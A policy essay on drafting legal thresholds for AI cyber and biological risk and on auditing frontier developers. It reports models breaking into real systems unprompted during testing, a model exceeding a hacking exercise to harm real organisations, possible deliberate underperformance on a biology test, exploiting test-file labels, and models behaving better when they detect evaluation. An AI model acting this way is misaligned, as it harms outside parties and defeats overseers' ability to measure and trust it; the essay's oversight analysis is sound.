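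A regulator can still use the calculation to decide what evidence to ask for. To bring the central estimate below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with public access. A developer that claims to achieve this should have to produce evidence, such as how often its identity checks admit impostors and how often attackers get around its filters. Companies already measure some of this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 8.5 percent still got through, and an attacker can try again after a refusal, so the refusal rate alone cannot show that access is below 1.5 percent.

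Two rows of the table need caution. The multiplier of 2 for downloadable weights does not reflect that publication is permanent. As AISI points out, the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. The near-zero multiplier for internal use is too low because the formula covers only people who misuse a model. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in internal testing, and nobody had told them to attack the company. A trigger that applied only on release would have missed them.

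### Why the total is not SB 53's measure

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and the estimate above both use the figure of $1 billion, but SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of separate attacks. The estimate's largest item, $19.2 billion from stolen passwords and accounts, consists of 1.92 million thefts of $10,000 each, which are all far below SB 53's figure.

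In the calculation, only attacks on critical infrastructure and compromises on a national scale cost more than $1 billion each on average. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model like Mythos Preview would hardly help with these, so by their figures it would cause about one extra incident of this kind every 380 years. If a prosecutor cited the $67.9 billion under SB 53, the defence could use the same table to rebut it. The 380-year figure is no more reliable than the rest of the estimate, since it also comes from guesses made before the Astra models. But a drafter still has to decide whether the law is about many ordinary crimes or one disaster, and choose the measure accordingly.

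### Whether the trigger still separates models

In April, AISI warned that tests without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models, and by the end of 2026 that had largely happened. By then AISI had built harder simulated networks, which it calls ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

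*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

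Regulators can no longer use TLO to determine which frontier models need the strictest safeguards, but they can still use it to identify models that are catching up. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models, yet Kimi K3 completed TLO once, only about three months after any model first did so. In the same month, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, which it considered the most cyber-capable downloadable model at the time of testing, got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. A TLO trigger would therefore have covered Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.2, although both are downloadable and were released within weeks of each other.

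That usefulness may not last long either. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three newer ranges with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Assuming Kimi K3.1 Pro would complete TLO, which is easier, a clause that relied on TLO alone would treat it and GPT-6.2 Astra alike.

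A law therefore needs at least two levels, as Anterola and colleagues also recommend. Zero Energy, which AISI and its partners spent five months building, could mark the higher one for now, although GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra always did. OpenAI made its August decision on Astra without such a test, relying on internal evaluations and expert assessments that could not rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI's results in December supported that classification.

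Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a harder test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its "Elite" challenges. But drafters need to check the difficulty labels on such tests before writing them into law. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, so a threshold set at "Medium" might be harder to reach than one set at "Hard".

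### The revised clause

> *Illustration, revised.*
>
> (a) A model reaches cyber level 1 if it completes the regulator's basic network test at least once in 59 runs, and level 2 if it completes the regulator's advanced network test at least once in 59 runs.
>
> (b) The regulator's schedule fixes the version of each test, the agent program and the computing budget. The tester shall switch off the model's cyber safeguards and count every run that starts, and may replace a run only for a fault listed in the schedule.
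>
> (c) A developer shall test each model before using it extensively inside the company, before releasing it, and after any further training.
>
> (d) At level 1, the developer shall not publish the model's weights, and shall filter public access and monitor internal use as the schedule requires. At level 2, the developer shall also restrict the model's advanced cyber functions to customers it has vetted to the schedule's standard.
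>
> (e) If a model completes the advanced test in more than half of its runs, the regulator shall publish a harder test within 180 days. Level 2 duties continue in the meantime.

To prove a breach of this clause, the state would need a test record and evidence that the developer released the model without a listed safeguard. It would not have to argue about what "significant" or "reasonably hardened" means. The clause goes further than Anterola and colleagues, who present their trigger as a reason for closer scrutiny, not as a rule on release.

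The ban on publishing weights is the part most open to dispute. Based on the published results, it would have covered Kimi K3 because the model succeeded once on an undefended network. It would also deny researchers and companies the benefits of running such a model on their own machines. A legislature that finds this too strict could move the ban to level 2, but then anyone could keep and modify a model that sometimes completes the basic attack. A state law would also do little about copies that a foreign company has already put online.

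The schedule would contain most of the technical judgement, including the budget, the filters and the standard for vetting. Vague wording could return if the schedule required "appropriate" filters, as Birch's framework did, so the regulator should describe each safeguard by a result that someone can test, such as the maximum share of prohibited requests that may get past the filters in a specified set of attacks.

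## Drafting a biological threshold when no agreed test exists

The companies word their cyberattack thresholds differently, but a regulator can choose an existing test. Anterola and colleagues find that the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean roughly the same thing. In each, a model crosses the threshold when it gives people with modest skills or resources real help towards a weapon. But there is no agreed test to show whether a model has done so.

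### Why the cyber method does not carry over

Estimates of harm from cyberattacks are rough, but researchers can correct them with data from victims' reports and from tests of models on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often attackers would try, how often they would succeed or how many people they would harm, so every term in the expected-harm formula is a guess. Experts can guess carefully, but they have no record of attacks to check their guesses against.

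Anterola and colleagues also looked for a single biological test that could be used the way the simulated network attack is used for cyber. It had to be one that leading models have not already mastered, that several companies accept, and that covers the whole path from plan to harm. None of their seven candidates meets all three conditions. Written questions about planning are too easy for current models. A harder set of virology questions is widely accepted but covers only part of the path. Trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole path, but companies do not run them in a standard way and outsiders cannot repeat them.

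Covering the whole path matters because an attacker has to succeed at every stage, and some stages require materials and practical skill as well as information. Suppose a model raises someone's chance of getting the information right from 40 to 80 percent, and that one such person in a hundred could do the practical work. The overall chance doubles, but only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, so drafters have to specify whether the legal threshold refers to the ratio or the absolute chance.

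Anterola and colleagues would count only gains at the practical stages, where most attempts would fail. They warn that these stages are becoming easier as software and laboratory automation take over some of the skilled work, so a finding that practical difficulty protects the public needs an expiry date.

### What the measurements show

In 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. This early result was reassuring, but it applies only to the models available at the time.

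Anthropic later ran trials in which PhD-level scientists wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, with or without its model. The control group had only the internet. The company registered in advance what it would treat as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic reported these results:

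| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift over control group | Critical failures, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 came very close to the first signal. Its figures imply that the control group scored about 0.339, so the assisted group needed an average only 0.01 higher to double that. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, but if each group had nine people whose scores typically varied by 0.15 (invented but plausible figures), the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7 times. If a law had attached duties to a ratio of 2, whether it covered Opus 4.5 would have depended on chance.

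The ratio also depends on the control group. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the later control group scored higher. If scores cannot exceed 1, as the scale suggests, no model could double the score of a control group that averaged above 0.5. Control scores could rise that high as ordinary search engines add AI, so a statute that uses a ratio should fix the year of the baseline tools, as OpenAI does by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

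Anthropic cautions that how well someone writes a protocol may not predict how well they carry it out, and that even one critical failure would probably ruin the result. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the difference could be noise, or that the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

A drafter also has to match each result to the right threshold. Anterola and colleagues list the 1.82 figure beside Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns people with basic training. But Anthropic ran that trial for the higher threshold, so it provides little evidence about novices.

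Few companies had run trials of this kind by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one of seven companies, Anthropic, as having run one, and describes a different trial with groups of only eight to ten people.

Two 2026 studies are stronger in different ways. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available, and better-trained users might get more.

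The two studies used different people, tasks and scoring, so the 4.16 figure does not mean that these models gave twice as much uplift as Opus 4.5. But a statute that set the threshold at "uplift of more than two times", with no further detail, would cover the 4.16 result and not the Opus 4.5 result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which novices were randomly assigned to use either language models or only the internet. They attempted five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. This design measures practical skill that written tests miss, but it is slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra exactly eight weeks later, so a trial that started on the first release day would have ended as the next model came out. The researchers also had an advisory board weigh the risks of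 publishing, and a law that makes developers disclose such results would need an exception for those too risky to publish.

### When doubt counts as crossing the line

Companies have responded to this uncertainty by treating a model as over the lower threshold when they cannot show that it is under. Anthropic said it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because "clearly ruling out" the risk was "not possible", as quoted in Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but chose a precautionary approach. Both companies still do this. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold, and conservatively assumed that it had.

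This is a sensible way to handle a danger that nobody can measure, and it has led companies to add safeguards to their products. But the companies can drop the practice, and outsiders cannot compare the classifications it produces. In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its biological threshold, three months after OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as above a similar one. The models may have differed, or the companies may have resolved the same doubt in opposite ways.

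Anthropic does not extend the practice to its higher threshold, for novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording a month earlier. The old wording required only significant help, so under it this statement would have come close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic voluntarily applied expanded safeguards to Mythos 5 and later to Mythos 5.1.

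Applying stricter safeguards as a precaution can also reduce the evidence about a model's capabilities. Anthropic explains that once suitable safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort, but a regulator then knows less about how far past the threshold the model might be. A law should therefore require testing even of developers that accept the stricter classification.

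### Fifty casualties or a pandemic

A drafter has to decide how large a disaster the threshold should cover. California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 until the company revised it in May 2026. COVID-19 caused about seven million reported deaths, roughly 140,000 times SB 53's figure. Anthropic's revised definition uses the term "catastrophic harm", its threshold for known weapons uses "catastrophic damages", and Google DeepMind's threshold uses "severe scale", all without a number.

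Suppose a model could help someone seriously injure 200 people in an attack that could not spread. Under SB 53, that would be a catastrophic risk. The model would not have met Anthropic's older threshold for novel weapons, and the company could argue that 200 injuries are not "catastrophic" under its current thresholds either. A test built around the worst pandemics would pass this model as safe.

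Anterola and colleagues concede that a threshold set at the companies' scale would trigger too late to match SB 53. They say the statute "already prohibits" the smaller attacks, but this overstates the law. SB 53 does not ban any level of risk, and its figure mainly determines what a framework has to address.

The thresholds in a framework have to address catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Anthropic says its two biological definitions apply in its compliance framework as well as in its voluntary policy. If a company reads its thresholds as covering only pandemic-scale disasters, the Attorney General could still argue that its framework leaves out part of what the law requires.

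Using the statute's lower figure everywhere would also bring in more models and more harmless questions. More people could manage an attack that injures 60 than one that kills millions, and the help they would need is harder to separate from ordinary science.

### Safeguards unless the developer rules out the danger

One way to draft the trigger is to write the precautionary practice into law and make the developer prove that it should not apply:

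> *Illustration.*
>
> (a) A developer shall apply the biological safeguards in the regulator's schedule to each covered model, unless it has shown the regulator before release that the model, with its safeguards switched off, would not materially help a person with an undergraduate science degree to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people with a biological weapon.
>
> (b) A developer may show this by proving that the model scores below the limit set in the schedule for each of its basic tests. The tester shall count a refusal as a correct answer.
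>
> (c) An inconclusive result does not satisfy paragraph (a). A developer that applies the safeguards shall still run the tests and report the results.
>
> (d) The schedule shall limit the share of ordinary medical and educational questions that the safeguards may block, and set a deadline for deciding research institutions' applications for fuller access.

To prove a breach, the state would have to show that the law covered the model, that a safeguard was missing and that the regulator had not accepted the developer's evidence. It would not have to prove uplift, so a company like Birch would gain nothing from vague wording.

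Paragraph (b) makes new use of old tests that every leading model passes. Developers of small or specialised models that fail these tests could avoid the duty at little expense, but developers of leading models could hardly avoid it, since they themselves say they cannot rule the danger out.

The clause also gives developers a reason to want low scores, which they could get by testing a model with too little computing power or too few tools. MCNAIR estimated that human participants in one of Anthropic's biology tasks had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1, the model they were competing against. Such a gap can arise without bad faith, so the schedule would have to specify the resources a model gets in testing, as a cyber schedule would.

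The greatest harm would be to legitimate research. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Some users reported that their work stopped halfway through a task.

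In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its filters, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related blocks fell by about 85 percent in its testing. So by the company's own later judgement, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. A statute that copied the first filters would have kept them in place until someone amended it. A statute with no limit on over-blocking would have given the company less reason to fix them, because it would penalise a developer for letting a dangerous answer through but not for refusing a student.

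Even after the change, Fable 5 restricted dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic offers vetted organisations a less restricted version, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a recently expanded programme for the life sciences. Vetting suits a large university better than an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad. The deadline in paragraph (d) would shorten the wait but not help a scientist who cannot prove an affiliation.

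### Several indicators and an expert panel

A second approach is to have a panel of experts look at several tests together and decide whether the model has crossed. Companies already work in roughly this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the lower threshold:

| Skill tested | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
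| Solving virology problems | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High, while noting that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Astra exceeded the threshold for tacit knowledge, the kind scientists learn by doing, only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Without that adjustment, training a model to refuse would have made it look less capable.

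A fixed rule such as "three tests out of four" would be fragile. OpenAI is considering retiring the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols because models may have become too good at them. Astra would then be above the cutoff on one of the two remaining tests, even though the model hadn't changed. A panel could take this into account and discard faulty tests. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of a model had inferred from a label left in the test files that each question had exactly one right answer.

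But experts can disagree about how much a model helps. When Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. A majority vote by a three-member panel would have produced a clear verdict that hid this split. MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below the higher threshold, but noted that the finding may have rested on fewer than ten experts. A statute that uses a panel should set a minimum size and a rule for ties, and require the panel to publish its reasons and any dissents where that is safe.

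Anterola and colleagues suggest a more formal version for when better data exist. Experts would estimate the uplift at each practical stage, a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations, and the trigger would fire if the overall uplift passed a set ratio, such as 2, "at the 90th percentile". Read literally, the trigger would fire if at least one simulation in ten showed more than a doubling. To require nine in ten, a drafter would have to write "10th percentile". This choice determines whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer, and a legislator could easily miss it. A research consortium working on the EU's AI Act is trying to develop the missing estimates.

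### Safeguards for every covered model

The simplest approach is to require the same basic biological safeguards on every model the law covers, whatever the tests show. The state would only have to prove that the model was covered and a safeguard was missing. Developers would have no reason to produce a low score. Leading companies are already close to this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for biology, including the fastest and cheapest.

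This approach depends heavily on which models the law covers, so it has the same weaknesses as compute thresholds. It also does not specify when safeguards should become stronger, so a legislature would still need some way to recognise a model that can replace a leading specialist. The approach would most affect developers who publish their models' weights. Since users can remove the filters, a duty to keep them working could amount to a ban on publishing weights.

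| Approach | Who bears the doubt | What the state has to prove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards unless ruled out | The developer | A safeguard was missing and no evidence had been accepted | Over-restriction; weak tests that favour the developer |
| Indicators and a panel | Whoever the panel's voting rule disfavours | The panel's finding and a missing safeguard | Slow decisions that rest on few people |
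| Safeguards on every covered model | The developer | A covered model lacked a safeguard | Filters on harmless models; little room for open weights |

The first approach is best for the lower threshold. It would treat today's leading models almost the same as the third would, while giving weaker models a way to avoid the requirements. Reversing the burden is harder to justify for the higher threshold, because the added safeguards restrict advanced research and many of the people they stop are scientists. A panel that must give reasons would judge that trade-off better, provided the basic safeguards stay in place while it deliberates.

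## Who measures, who decides and on what evidence

Suppose a legislature has enacted the revised cyber clause, which requires stronger safeguards if a model completes the regulator's basic test even once. Alder's model completes it in two of 59 runs. If Alder ran the tests and keeps the only record, it could report 59 failures, either dishonestly or because its staff blamed the two successes on faulty equipment. The state could not distinguish that report from one for a model that had failed every time, so the clause's precise wording would help it prove a breach only if it could get the evidence.

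Companies also overlook evidence they are not trying to hide. By the end of July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, staff collecting material to share with METR found a fourth incident in records that the automated search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It might have taken much longer to find the fourth incident if it had not been preparing records for an outsider.

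### Five ways to check a developer

Developers will always run most of the tests, because they have each model before anyone else and know best how to draw out its abilities. A law that relies on these tests alone costs the state little, but it leaves each company to judge results that could delay its own product.

A developer can hire an auditor, as companies do for their accounts, but in AI the contract usually determines what the auditor sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that the public rarely learns the terms of these contracts, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

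Independent verification organisations are also private bodies, but the government decides which ones qualify and can remove those that do poor work. This guards against incompetent auditors, though it does less to prevent lenient auditing if each developer can still choose among the licensed organisations.

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees. Britain's AISI has the expertise to build tests that companies cite, but such institutes usually examine a model and see little of the company's internal records. Their testing can also cause harm. AISI deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access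 is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

The newest option is to place evaluators inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, and kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

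Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. The revocation problem matters most for a drafter, because a statute can fix it by making access a legal duty. Social ties are harder to address. A law could bar evaluators from assessing companies where they have close personal relationships, and impose a waiting period on moves between evaluators and AI companies, but both rules would shrink an already small pool of experts.

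| Who measures | Independence | Access | Expertise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Complete | High | Little for the state |
| Hired auditor | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Moderate; the developer pays |
| Licensed verification organisation | Better, but depends on who selects it | Whatever the law requires | Checked by the state | Moderate, plus the cost of licensing |
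| Government testers | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Usually the model, seldom internal records | High at a few institutes | Public money |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who appoints and can remove them | Close to an employee's | Has to be high | High and continuous |

These options work best together. The developer can test every model, a government institute can repeat a sample of the tests, and an embedded evaluator can check that the developer's records are complete.

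### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a developer did what its framework promised, or whether the promises were good enough. An auditor checking compliance would quickly find that Alder had skipped the outside test it promised, but would probably report that Birch had complied, because Birch had promised only "appropriate safeguards". An auditor checking adequacy would ask whether the filters both companies used were strong enough for models this good at hacking, and would have to reach the same conclusion about both companies.

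Compliance audits need little more than full records and a competent reader. They help show that a company has kept its promises, which the public otherwise has to take on trust. But if the law funds only these audits, developers with the vaguest frameworks will get the cleanest reports, because vague commitments are harder to break.

An adequacy audit needs a standard for how much risk is tolerable. If the law doesn't set one, the auditor has to, and companies will prefer the auditor with the lowest standard. The FRONTIER Act provides a standard, though a poor one, in its test of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk.

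In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that even the simpler kind of checking is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She still considers verification a valuable role for outsiders. Her objection is strong against adequacy audits for loss of control, but much weaker against a check that a company ran a named cyber test and applied the listed safeguards. A legislature could also answer part of it by requiring developers to state, in a standard form, which test they ran, what result they got and what they conclude from it.

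The depth of an audit also matters. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information and covers the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A statute that requires "an independent audit" without specifying a level could therefore result in the shallowest kind.

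### The legal versions

Of these checks, only the one in Illinois is both enacted and compulsory. SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law also relies on published frameworks, so anyone judging it should check whether auditors measure a developer against more than its own framework, since Birch could otherwise pass every year.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, covers verifiers instead of developers. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a system for designating organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, which must later report annually to the agency and the legislature, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. A California State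 Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described verification organisations as "super-auditors", able to fill the adequacy role by judging whether a model exceeds the legal minimum.

But SB 813 does not require developers to use them, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Under an early version, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that incentive, which leaves developers with less reason to volunteer but also makes them less likely to look for an organisation that certifies easily.

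Nine days after SB 813 became law, Newsom told the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* also asked for advice on a compulsory version, in which these organisations would work inside large developers and verify their frameworks and risk assessments. It suggests that verification should follow standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Read literally, this would let a private body choose the standard it applies. A drafter who adopts the idea should require a public agency to approve the standard.

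The July version of the FRONTIER Act separates checking compliance from judging whether safeguards are adequate. Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit and would have to publish a redacted report. The largest developers would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier, which would judge the adequacy of their safeguards and could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no consequence for a less urgent finding, such as that Birch's filters are too weak but nobody is yet planning an attack. Requiring the developer to correct the problem by a set date would fill that gap.

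AB 1 and the SAFE AI Act draft would put evaluators inside the companies. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to large developers, so a company could not pick a friendly one. The SAFE AI Act draft would use government evaluators, who would not depend on fees, but the government would have to hire people whom AI companies also want.

| Law or bill | Who checks | Compulsory | Timing in December 2026 |
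|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor, once a year | Yes, for large developers | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations the state designates | No | State must act by January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Annual auditor; also a licensed verifier for the very largest developers | Yes | Not enacted; since revised |
| AB 1 | Embedded evaluators the state assigns | Yes, for large developers | Introduced December 7 |
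| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, which show how much an outside reviewer can check. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in the report alone.

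Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but METR thought the company's report failed to show this. A law has to specify whether it requires low risk or an adequate assessment before release. Anthropic would probably have met the first requirement but might have broken the second, even though nothing went wrong. Requiring the assessment is better, because a regulator deciding on release day cannot use evidence that arrives months later.

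In October METR reviewed a different claim, that misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, without the broader access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company was reviewing it.

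METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples missing from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have learned this, which is a good argument for giving verifiers unredacted documents.

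So METR could say that a catastrophe was unlikely for the time being and identify weak evidence, but it could not establish that the models had the goals Anthropic intended. Its main reason for reassurance also weakens as models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A statute should require this, or a developer could cite October's finding in support of a much stronger model the following spring.

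The third review had far better access, including a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". That threshold concerns AI's contribution to AI research, which Anthropic has found hard to define. If a law had attached safeguards to the threshold, the outcome would still have depended on who bore the burden of proof, even with this much access. A finding of "plausible" would not establish a breach if the state had to prove the crossing, but it would probably be enough to require the safeguards if the developer had to rule the crossing out.

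### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a problem for all five kinds of evaluator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it every time.

Evaluators can look at the same results and disagree about whether models behaved better because they detected a test. After the exercise in which Mythos 5 affected real organisations, AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two explanations: training had improved, or the newer models detected that they were being evaluated. A regulator that saw only the scores would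 have recorded an improvement under either explanation.

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which weakens any law that relies on a single test before release. Embedded evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over checking one model at release, at least for risks from misalignment. A statute could also require developers to report how often a model's recorded reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. This evidence would be imperfect, since a model may suspect a test without writing so, but the regulator could use it to decide when to distrust a good score.

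The problem is smaller for tests of ability than for tests of conduct. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the test. Results are mostly in doubt when a model fails at a dangerous task or behaves well, so a law can safely treat a dangerous result as decisive while requiring more evidence to support a reassuring one.

### Trade secrets and the auditor's bill

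Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic says that parts of it could help malicious actors and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. But a company that controls redactions can also remove embarrassing material. METR's terms for the November review offer a workable compromise. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

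Evaluators who hold secrets also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Letting evaluators read the most sensitive files only on the developer's premises would reduce this danger. It would also make them depend on the developer's equipment, so the law should penalise a developer for cutting off their access.

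Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money, which is a less obvious form of dependence. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of computing credits for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the attackers. OpenAI could have declined to provide them, and the nonprofit might then have had to do a smaller investigation or none, though this doesn't show that the investigation was biased. Even for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, $400,000 is less than 0.1% of revenue.

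The FRONTIER Act would let each of the largest developers retain its own verifier, and would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers remained independent. That would reveal a problem after it had developed. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urge work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. One such arrangement would send the money through the regulator:

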